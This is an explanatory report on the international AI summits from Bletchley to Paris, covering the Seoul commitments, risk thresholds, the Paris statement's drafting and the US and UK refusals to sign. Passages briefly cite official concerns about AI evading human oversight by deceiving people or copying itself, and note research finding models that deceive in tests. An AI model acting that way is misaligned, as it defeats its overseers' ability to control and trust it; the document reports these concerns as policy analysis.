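# The shift from safety to action and impact at the Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026 AI summits

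## What had the first two AI summits asked of governments and AI companies?

The AI summits are international meetings where political leaders, ministers and technology executives discuss how to govern artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and meetings in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) followed. The series began in response to the dangers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. By the New Delhi summit, most of the agenda concerned investment, adoption and access to the technology. The names also changed, from the AI Safety Summit in Britain to the AI Action Summit in France and the AI Impact Summit in India.

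Paris was also a deadline. At Seoul, nine months earlier, both companies and governments had promised to produce something before the French summit opened.

### How a summit works

Governments end each summit with a negotiated text that is not legally binding. The series has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo led from Oxford, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described the choice of hosts as ad hoc and warned that a host that sets the agenda alone may pursue only its own national interests. They also saw advantages in this loose arrangement. A president or prime minister who can shape an event tends to give it political support, and a regular date gives companies a deadline to work towards. But they noted that the early hosts knew a good deal about the safety of advanced AI and that later hosts might know less.

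Eighteen months later, in an update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) still found informal structures, "host-driven agendas" and an improvised secretariat. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, add that nobody is responsible for tracking promises from one summit to the next. A promise made at one summit is therefore taken up at the next only if the new host wants it to be. Switzerland has also chosen its own theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", for the fifth summit in June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

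### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first summit was small, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Twenty-eight countries and the European Union, including the United States, China, France and India, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or by escaping their developers' control, and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They assigned "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the companies that build frontier AI, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration set no deadline and required no particular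 document from any company. Participants left bolder ideas for the summits in South Korea and France, such as making voluntary commitments legally binding and presuming that a model is dangerous until someone has shown it to be safe.

### Seoul, May 2024: what governments promised

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit. Leaders met by video on 21 May, and ministers met the next day. Leaders, ministers and companies issued separate texts, which people often confuse when they argue about what "Seoul" promised.

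The Seoul Declaration, the leaders' text, had the fewest signatories: ten countries (the G7 members, Australia, Singapore and South Korea) and the European Union. The Australian Department of Industry reproduces it along with the ministers' text in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and backed the spread of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models. Britain had launched the first one at Bletchley. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, which RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* connects with a turn towards national security. In an annex, the leaders said they might share information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate". They did no more than "note" the companies' promises.

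Twenty-seven countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, including the next two summit hosts, France and India. Chinese officials attended the ministers' meeting, but China "is not part of the agreements", as MLex reported in *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

This statement already contains much of what Paris and New Delhi later made central. Ministers wrote about easier access to AI resources for start-ups and universities, AI in public services, linguistic diversity, and joint research with developing countries. The agenda that France and India inherited was therefore already broader than safety. The safety passages are still the most specific in the document. Ministers wrote that AI could pose severe risks if it were able to give real help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or to evade human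 oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

They also promised work on risk thresholds, the levels at which a company or government regards a severe risk as intolerable unless it is reduced. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives an example from aviation, where the US regulator requires that the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no comparable accident record from which to calculate such odds, and a general-purpose model can do harm in too many ways to list. Developers therefore tend to use capability thresholds instead. They test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen, and require stronger safeguards if it can.

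Ministers made a modest commitment here. They said they "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. No country promised to adopt or enforce a threshold. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, made the commitment sound firmer in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, saying that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model and that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

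After the Seoul summit, the OECD ran an expert survey and a public consultation. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, it held a two-hour session on thresholds with the British institute at an engineering school outside Paris. The OECD's programme for *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear industry, and a panel titled "Why (or why not) thresholds?" Whether to use thresholds was still an open question nine months after Seoul. The published account of the session records no agreed threshold and ends with a list of unsolved problems, including how to measure a threshold and what to do when a model crosses one. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, a hostile commentary, said Paris had "ignored" the Seoul promises "entirely". That slightly overstates the case, since an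 official side event took them up, but this fell far short of ministers considering proposals.

### Seoul, May 2024: what companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined on the eve of the Paris summit, MLex (2025) reported, bringing the total to twenty.

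The full text, which AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs. The companies promised to:

1. Assess the risks of a frontier model throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Results from outside evaluators should count too, where appropriate.
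2. Set risk thresholds, explain how they chose them, give specific examples of situations they would find intolerable, and monitor how close a model has come.
3. Describe how they will keep risks within the thresholds, for instance by changing a model's behaviour or by protecting its unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.
4. Lay down in advance what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They may continue to develop and release it only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the line. If no safeguard can achieve that, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
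5. Keep investing in their ability to do all of the above, and take account of emerging standards and science.
6. Assign people, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company to carry the promises out.
7. Report publicly on how they are doing so, except where publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. Details too sensitive to publish should still go to "trusted actors", among them the company's home government.
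8. Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in judging the risks, the adequacy of the company's plan and its compliance.

The fourth promise understandably attracted most of the attention, because in it companies accepted that there are models they should not build. Its weakness is that each company sets its own limits, runs or commissions the tests, and decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. The text provides for no inspector and no penalty. Companies may also revise their approach as the science develops, as long as they publicly explain the changes.

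The signatories did agree that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". A company that defined its thresholds too vaguely to check would fall short of this commitment, and outsiders could point that out. The UK government gathered experts' reactions in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, and some of those experts valued the commitments largely for this reason. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, expected them to help the public judge whether a company was doing enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report on AI risk, welcomed them but thought they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

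Only one item had a date on it. Each company was to publish a safety framework, its plan for measuring severe risks from its models and for acting when they pass a set level, by the Paris summit. A few developers had been publishing such plans since September 2023, so Seoul extended an existing habit to companies that did not yet have it. (According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, twelve companies had eventually published one.)

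Besides a framework, outsiders might want safety disclosure in the wider sense, meaning information on a particular model's dangerous capabilities, test results, safeguards and any incidents. The Seoul companies promised some of this too, as part of public reporting, but with no deadline and with the exceptions already described. Usage disclosure, by contrast, is aggregated, anonymised information on how people use a company's models. It can show that a country's farmers or teachers are taking up AI, but it reveals little about whether those models could help someone attack that country's power grid.

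### Why a middle power wants safety disclosure

Most of the governments at these summits have no frontier AI developer in their countries. Many are middle powers, meaning states with significant diplomatic or economic influence that do not lead in frontier AI, such as Britain, France, India, Japan, South Korea and Canada. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI, and no other country has a model in the top fifty. Nearly all other countries rent access from abroad.

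Suppose a developer in California trains a model that turns out to be very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and a criminal group uses it against hospitals in Manchester or Chennai. Neither British nor Indian law governed how the company trained or tested the model. The company may have known about the capability for months. If the British or Indian government had also known, it could have told hospitals to patch their systems or pressed the company for stronger safeguards before release.

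A jurisdiction with no frontier developer "cannot regulate at the point of model creation", according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). It can still set conditions on how companies deploy models in its market and on what they must demonstrate first. Its leverage depends on the size of that market. Britain hosted the first summit and built the first safety institute, yet Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, judge that it lacks both America's direct influence over the industry and the EU's power to shape markets. Governments also differ widely in their ability to audit complex AI systems, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), which is often a further difficulty for poorer states.

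A country that refused to buy foreign AI would still be exposed, because attackers can use models its government never approved. Sovereign AI, meaning a country's ability to build, run or control the AI it depends on, would help if a foreign supplier cut off access, but it would not stop anyone from misusing a foreign model.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments reserved some information for confidential channels because publishing everything could help people do harm. A detailed report on how a model helped a tester design a pathogen, for example, would be useful to someone planning an attack. But the only governments the companies named as recipients were "home governments", which they defined by the location of a company's headquarters. Nine of the original sixteen signatories had their headquarters in the United States. Companies could also share the information with other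 trusted recipients, but they were not obliged to include any foreign government.

Bletchley had offered a partial remedy in *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement issued by the UK government as chair. Ten countries and the EU planned to share evaluation results with the countries where a model would be deployed, where they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". China was not part of that group. The plan also depended on governments being able to test the models. By late April 2024, three of the four major developers that had agreed to pre-release testing had not yet given the British institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Two years later, an American executive order invited developers to let US agencies test models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the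 face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

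## How did the Paris summit move the agenda from safety to action?

France began moving the summit agenda away from safety in March 2024, before the Seoul summit and while Joe Biden was still president. The shift therefore predates the new American administration, whose vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety.

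### The French plan of March 2024

The plan came from the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a group of experts that advised the government. Its co-chair, Anne Bouverot, later organised the summit as President Emmanuel Macron's special envoy. In the commission's report, *AI* (2024), the members worried most about economic decline. The United States was investing twenty times as much in AI as France, and three or four times as much after allowing for its greater wealth. The commission asked for €5 billion of public money a year for five years, a €10 billion investment fund, and simpler procedures for building computing centres.

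They called their opening chapter "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". They wrote that today's systems "will not lead to the end of humanity", but that people could use them for cyberattacks and disinformation, and that a handful of companies or countries could end up controlling the technology. They thought existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) had dominated discussion at Bletchley, where France had wanted more attention to the benefits.

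Yet this plan was stricter in one respect than anything agreed at Bletchley or Seoul. The commission wanted France to use its summit to launch a World AI Organization, founded by treaty, that would set binding standards for AI systems and for how auditors examine them. States and intergovernmental bodies would make up half of the membership, and representatives of research, companies, public-interest groups and local areas the other half. A separate international fund would spend about €500 million a year on open AI services and independent research. Big investors in computing power would set aside 1 per cent of that power for developing countries.

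Besides the new organisation, the commission proposed four directions for the summit: AI for the common good, open innovation, the future of work, and safe and secure systems. The summit's programme closely matched these. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) lists five topics: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance.

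Safety had been the reason for meeting at Bletchley, but the French plan placed it under "trust", one of five topics. The commission had wanted countries to agree on standards and evaluation methods, partly to protect users and partly to create a "framework of trust" in which AI businesses could grow. In the French plan, much of safety's value lay in helping people to adopt AI.

### Which choices came before the American election?

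France had settled on the name by May 2024, when ministers in Seoul referred to "the AI Action Summit in France" (quoted in Transformer's *Leaked*). In July, four months before Donald Trump won the presidency, an analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, found that France had "deprioritized" frontier risks in favour of openness and innovation. The analysis interpreted this as at least partly a reaction against the British and American habit of treating AI as a security problem.

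Work on the governance topic probably began before the election too. Abhishek Singh of India's technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry chaired a working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. Singh and Verdier write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that the group met for seven months, so it probably started around July 2024.

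India also co-chaired the summit as a whole. Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued there for open-source systems, whose code anyone can inspect and adapt, and for access to AI across the global South. These were practical concerns for a country of 1.4 billion people that mostly uses other countries' frontier AI, and they fitted the French programme well.

On 2 December 2024, EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate the closing text, and they discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, as the Council of the European Union records. Biden's officials contributed to the drafting before they left office on 20 January, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025). That month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best, and Trump announced Stargate, a plan for huge investment in American AI infrastructure.

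These events may well have made the summit more competitive in tone, but they cannot explain France's focus on investment and inclusion, which predated them.

### What did Paris produce?

The summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, far more than Bletchley. Around 100 side events took place over about ten days. *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this size made consensus much harder but suited a host that wanted to attract investors. Results were uneven across the five topics, and those on governance and safety fell furthest short of the commission's plan.

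| Summit topic | What the commission proposed in March 2024 | What came out of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Global governance | A World AI Organization with binding standards | Renewed support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel |
| Public interest AI | A fund of about €500 million a year, and 1 per cent of computing power for developing countries | A foundation with an endowment of $400 million |
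| Future of work | An international project on AI and employment | Plans for a network of observatories, and a voluntary company pledge |
| Innovation and culture | Shared data, an open ecosystem and competition policy | Investment pledges, and a stated wish to avoid market concentration |
| Trust in AI | Common standards and evaluation methods | Praise for the work of earlier summits |

Macron announced about €109 billion in private investment pledges for France, to be spent over several years. This was more than four times the public money that the commission had requested over five years. The United Arab Emirates was expected to finance a data centre campus with €30 billion to €50 billion, and Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, was expected to invest another €20 billion. Macron promoted France's nuclear electricity as a reason to invest. Adapting Trump's slogan about drilling for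 oil, he told the audience that in France "it's 'plug, baby, plug'", as Euronews (2025) reported.

The EU followed with InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion. A group of more than 60 European companies and investors accounted for €150 billion, and the European Commission promised the other €50 billion. It set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to train very large models. The headline figure overstates the new public money, since the first public contributions were to come from existing EU programmes, according to Pilain's *Paris AI Summit*, a law firm briefing. Within hours of announcing the plan, the Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation.

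The first official follow-up was a May note, the Council of the European Union's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). In it, France called the summit "a diplomatic success, but also an economic one" and asked for regular progress reports on InvestAI from July, but gave no figures for money raised or spent. Macron also announced a third phase of France's national AI strategy at the summit, but the government worked out its outlines only over the following months, according to the French court of auditors, the Cour des comptes (2025).

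The governments of Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia founded a public interest AI initiative to pay for shared data, open tools and technical help. Its foundation, Current AI, also had support from philanthropies and companies. The $400 million endowment was less than the commission had wanted to spend every year. In a note attached to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), Italy said it would decide later whether to join the initiative because "there are not enough details about it".

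The Paris summit was the first in the series to discuss AI's energy use. The International Energy Agency promised to launch an observatory on 10 April 2025 to collect data on AI's electricity needs. France and two UN agencies also started a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI. It had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). Britain supported the coalition even though it refused to sign the summit's closing statement, as Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) points out.

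**Work.** Governments backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. Companies could also sign a separate promise, the Élysée's *Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work*, to consult workers, train them and protect their privacy. A working group would propose indicators by September 2025, and companies' self-assessments could then go to the 2026 G7 summit in France. Companies would still be judging their own performance, as with the Seoul commitments. But the pledge shows that the organisers could attach dates and measurements to a voluntary promise, which makes it harder to explain the lack of them in the summit's passage on safety by the nature of such texts.

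### The Paris statement, paragraph by paragraph

The AI Action Summit closed with the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) (the "Paris statement"). It has six paragraphs and applies only to civilian uses of AI.

In the statement's first paragraph, the signatories say they aim to advance the public interest and close digital divides, the gaps in access to technology between and within countries. They link these aims to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and favour open AI models, subject to each country's rules.

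The second paragraph is about diversity and inequality. Signatories want AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and stress the urgency of helping developing countries build their own AI capacities. The paragraph lists "safe" as one of six qualities without explaining what a safe system would be.

The third and longest paragraph sets six priorities: access, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation. To deliver them, the signatories point to three initiatives, on public interest AI, energy and jobs. Governments "have launched" only the first. On energy, the signatories report a discussion and "welcome" the observatory, and on jobs they "recognize the need" for more knowledge.

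In the fourth paragraph, the signatories call for a broad reflection on global governance that covers safety, development, human rights, gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property, among other things. They also reaffirm an earlier UN commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel. These bodies are the closest the text comes to the commission's World AI Organization, but they would discuss and advise, whereas the commission wanted an organisation that could set binding standards.

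The fifth paragraph deals with safety. The signatories "commend" Bletchley and Seoul as essential to cooperation on AI safety and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". These included companies' commitments to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit, but the signatories don't undertake to check whether the companies did so. They end the paragraph by promising to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to "continue the work on AI transparency".

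The word "risks" appears only here in the statement, and it refers to disinformation and similar harms. The signatories do not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control, all of which Bletchley or Seoul had covered, and they also leave out risk thresholds. The promise on transparency could include safety disclosure, but it could also mean labels on AI-generated images. It places no duty on any company, sets no date, and does not specify who would judge progress. It would not help a government learn what a frontier developer had found in its tests.

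The sixth paragraph of the Paris statement lists upcoming meetings, including one in Kigali and one in China, but not India's summit, where governments could have revisited the promises made in Seoul.

### How did the wording change?

Earlier drafts were more ambitious. One anticipated an international consensus on AI governance, according to MLex's *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit*. The most important change for safety weakened the wording on company promises. In an early draft, signatories "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on these promises, as Hersey reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (2025). In the final text, they only "note" them. The drafters also removed a mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

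By 4 February the drafters had also scaled back the language on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance, and had given the UN more prominence at the expense of the OECD, according to Hersey (2025) in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*. The pledge on work may preserve some of the earlier wording, since it quotes the declaration as promising to "protect human rights, fundamental freedoms and the environment" and to promote social justice, but the final statement has no such sentence.

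Most of this shift had happened before the public saw the text. Transformer published a draft dated 30 January that is almost word for word the same as the statement countries signed on 11 February. Critics attacked the draft for a week, with no visible effect on the final text.

One sentence was different in the version sent to EU governments on 7 February, which survives as the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). In that version, signatories reported that they had "worked towards a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". The January draft and the final text both have a vaguer sentence about taking note of discussions elsewhere. Singh and Verdier's working group had spent seven months on the mapping. The two chairs described that work in their own statement, so the governments that signed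 the Paris statement did not have to endorse it.

Jessica Galissaire, an expert quoted by Euronews, blamed the text's weakness on the number of countries drafting it, saying that the lowest common denominator often leads to "a very weak statement, or even platitudes". Her explanation is plausible for the monitoring clause, because more than thirty of the countries that signed in Paris had not signed the ministers' text in Seoul and had little reason to police promises made there.

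The number of participants is a weaker explanation for the declaration's silence on severe risks, since France, India and China had all accepted the Bletchley warning of "catastrophic" harm fifteen months earlier. The text also does not look like an attempt to please Trump, because the drafters kept "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title. The priorities France chose in 2024 probably mattered more than either, though the drafts do not show who asked for each cut.

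### How many countries signed?

Published counts of the statement's signatories range from 58 to 63. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 countries on 11 February. The Élysée's list, issued with the statement that day, also has 58 country entries, but it names only 57 countries because Estonia appears twice. Fifteen organisations are listed after the countries, including the UN, the European Commission and the AI company Hugging Face.

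A later copy on the Canadian Prime Minister's website corrects the error and adds Cambodia. That makes 58 countries, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. Some accounts, including New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), misreport this total as "60 countries".

The figure of 61 came from the Élysée a day after the summit, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025) reported that the French presidency had said more countries might still join, so late signatures may explain part of the rise. Sources also differ in what they count. CSIS includes regional blocs in its 61, while Climate Action counts 61 countries and adds the two unions to reach 63. The safest figure is 58 countries, because it comes with a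 list of names.

The Paris statement had about twice as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration. China signed it, but the United States and Britain did not.

### The critics and the organisers

People who worried about advanced AI were angry about the draft before the summit opened. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Transformer reported that Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British safety institute, told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete on technical research or on government testing of AI systems.

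Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because he expected AI to match human abilities within a few years and thought governments should show more urgency. He wanted the next summit to cover not only the risks of AI but also the coming economic upheaval and the "need for democracies to keep the lead" (quoted by Hersey). That last subject would have been awkward in a text that China was to sign.

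The arrangements in Paris supported the critics' view that safety had become marginal. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that organisations presented their work on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around the city, and that the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, was discussed in a back room. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* notes that the official programme had no session in which companies reported on the frameworks they had promised in Seoul.

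Bouverot defended these choices bluntly. Before the summit she dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them, Transformer reported. Nobody could point to a catastrophe that AI had caused, but researchers had begun to find models that deceived people in tests, and the Seoul signatories had asked for thresholds so that they could act before any disaster. Bouverot did take other dangers seriously, and in her opening address she called AI's environmental path "unsustainable".

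Responding to the refusals to sign, Macron stressed the need for "rules" and for a "framework of trust", according to The Brussels Times. The commission had argued in nearly the same words in March 2024 that trust helps AI to spread. At the summit, Macron also called on the EU to simplify its regulation. The European model he described in his speech would protect intellectual property, creativity and children. CSIS observed that he left out fundamental rights and safety, on which the EU had built its AI policy since 2020.

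Others defended the new agenda. An article on eTrade for all, a UN-led trade platform, called the shift "a leap forward" from speculative long-term risks to immediate problems. In a speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that AI's power "sits in the hands of a few" while most developing countries are left out. This is a strong case for a wider summit, because Bletchley had offered little beyond a warning to governments without the computing power or skilled staff to use AI. The Australian government saw no break with the earlier summits. *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, published by its Department of Industry, describes the text as building on the two earlier declarations.

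Many people who work on AI's present harms were also unhappy with the Paris summit, which makes the claim that it shifted attention from distant dangers to present ones less convincing. Claire Fernandez of EDRi, a European digital rights network, told Hersey that the summit had "completely ignored" the damage AI does to people and the environment. ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, complained in *AI Summit* of lip service to human rights amid a rush of investment announcements.

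The only risk the statement named explicitly was to information integrity, a central concern for the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF). In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, RSF welcomed the reference, which had been absent from the Seoul Declaration, but found no practical measures to support it. Some supporters of inclusion were also disappointed. Nicolás Grossman, who directs an international index on responsible AI, told New America that the summit had "missed the opportunity to address the deep global inequalities" to which AI contributes.

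## Why did the United States and Britain refuse to sign the Paris statement?

The United States published no formal explanation for its refusal, so the evidence for its reasons comes from a speech by Vice-President JD Vance and what officials told reporters. Britain gave a one-sentence explanation, which ministers were still repeating five months later, but it never said which wording it objected to. Both countries had signed the closing texts at the earlier summits in Bletchley and Seoul.

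### Vance's argument

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025, during his first foreign trip as vice-president. His speech lasted about 15 minutes and was about the kind of AI policy governments should have. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he never mentioned the statement. He said that conferences on new technology are often "too risk averse", and that the opposite attitude was needed for AI because of its promise for jobs, health care, national security and free expression. He then made four points.

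Vance's first point was that the Trump administration would make sure companies built the most powerful AI systems in the United States, with American chips. It also wanted other countries to choose American technology. He said the United States did not want to act alone, and he called for "international regulatory regimes" as long as they helped people create AI.

His second point was that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He objected most strongly to foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said America would not accept it. He gave two EU laws as examples. He accused the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, of making companies police "so-called misinformation". He said complying with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, cost smaller firms so much that some blocked European users instead.

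Vance also said that the companies calling for strict regulation were often the ones that already led the market, so governments should ask whether a rule served the public or "the incumbent". This is a reasonable worry, because a large company can afford costs that would ruin a start-up. The argument is strongest against laws that cover firms of every size and weaker against safety disclosure by frontier developers, since only very well-funded companies can build frontier AI.

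Third, Vance wanted AI to be free of "ideological bias". He recalled image generators that had depicted George Washington as black, and promised that American systems would never restrict free speech. He accused authoritarian governments of using AI for censorship and surveillance, and warned countries against relying on their cheap technology. He did not name China, but its vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, was sitting a few yards away, according to The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* (2025).

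In his fourth point, Vance said AI would make people more productive and would "never replace human beings", and he promised American workers a say in all major federal policy decisions.

US Vice President JD Vance mentioned safety mainly to play down its importance. He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end of his speech he added that not all safety concerns would "go out the window", but that "focus matters", without saying which concerns he would keep.

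The speech had admirers, including the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Its *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* argued that strict rules would weaken Western companies and let autocracies fill the gap. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a British non-profit, called the speech "confused". She told Computer Weekly that Vance had championed competition and workers' voices, "the very things regulation is needed for".

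Vance's speech leaves much of the refusal unexplained. The Paris statement places no duties on American companies, and its signatories shared several of his aims: more innovation, less market concentration and good effects on work. The disagreement about regulation was also smaller than Vance suggested. Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, both promised to cut red tape that week, as Hallam (2025) reports in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*.

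Bias is the clearest link between the speech and the statement. In the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, scholars suggested that some people might see "ideological bias" in the statement's call for AI that is inclusive and follows international frameworks.

### What did American negotiators reportedly object to?

According to the Law Gazette, the administration "declined to set out its reasons". Accounts of its position in the talks come from the press, which relied mostly on unnamed sources.

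An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism (governing through agreements and organisations with many member states) had put the Americans off. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* reproduces that report. The Times reported that the Americans had pushed to remove the words "inclusive and sustainable", according to the copy in Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*. According to an earlier Times story, which RUSI summarises, the United States insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. CSIS also lists references to diversity among the reported objections.

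| American objection | Evidence | What the signed statement contains |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rules for American companies | On record, in Vance's speech | No duties for companies |
| Ideological bias in AI | On record, in Vance's speech | Calls for inclusive AI, diversity and gender equality, which some may regard as bias |
| Multilateral governance | Reported, from an unnamed official | A priority on international cooperation |
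| The words "inclusive and sustainable" | Reported | Both words, in the title |
| AI's environmental impact | Reported | A passage on AI and energy |
| The United Nations | Reported | Support for a UN dialogue and scientific panel |
| Existential risk | Reported | No mention |

The reported objections fit the text better than the speech does. All of them concern something the drafters kept, except the objection to existential risk, which the draft of 30 January already left out. The drafters may have given way to the Americans on this in the ten days after Trump took office, but France had played down the subject since early 2024 and needed little persuading. The text barely changed after 30 January, so if American negotiators were still asking for cuts in February, they got almost none.

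These reports warrant some caution. The Financial Times relied on an official whose government had signed and who may have wanted to present the Americans as the obstacle. Some coverage also made the statement sound more demanding than it was. The Law Gazette quoted it as calling for "a strong, inclusive global governance framework", a phrase that does not appear in the text the AI Action Summit published.

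China's signature is another possible reason. The Times reported that Vance walked out of a gala dinner in protest at Chinese comments, and his speech was hostile to Beijing. However, none of these reports attributes the American refusal to China's signature, and the United States under Biden had signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China.

### What did the British government say?

At lunchtime on 11 February, Downing Street refused to comment on "live" discussions, according to LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025). By late afternoon, Britain said it agreed with "much of the leaders' declaration" but felt that the declaration did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with "harder questions around national security".

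Other explanations that day were less consistent. A Downing Street spokesman said the text "did not reflect the UK's policy positions on opportunity and security", LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reported. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, mentioned "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with", according to Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) of MLex. A person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive". That is hard to reconcile with the official answer that the text was too vague, since a government with that complaint would normally want to add to the text.

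Members of both Houses of Parliament tried to find out more. On 12 February a member of the Lords asked whether the government would suggest any amendments. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his reply two weeks later, the science minister, Lord Vallance (2025), gave the same two reasons and suggested no amendments.

The most informative reply came on 7 March from Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*. She wrote that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security, but that negotiators had not reached "agreement on all parts of the declaration". Britain had therefore argued over particular passages, and officials presumably recorded what they had asked for.

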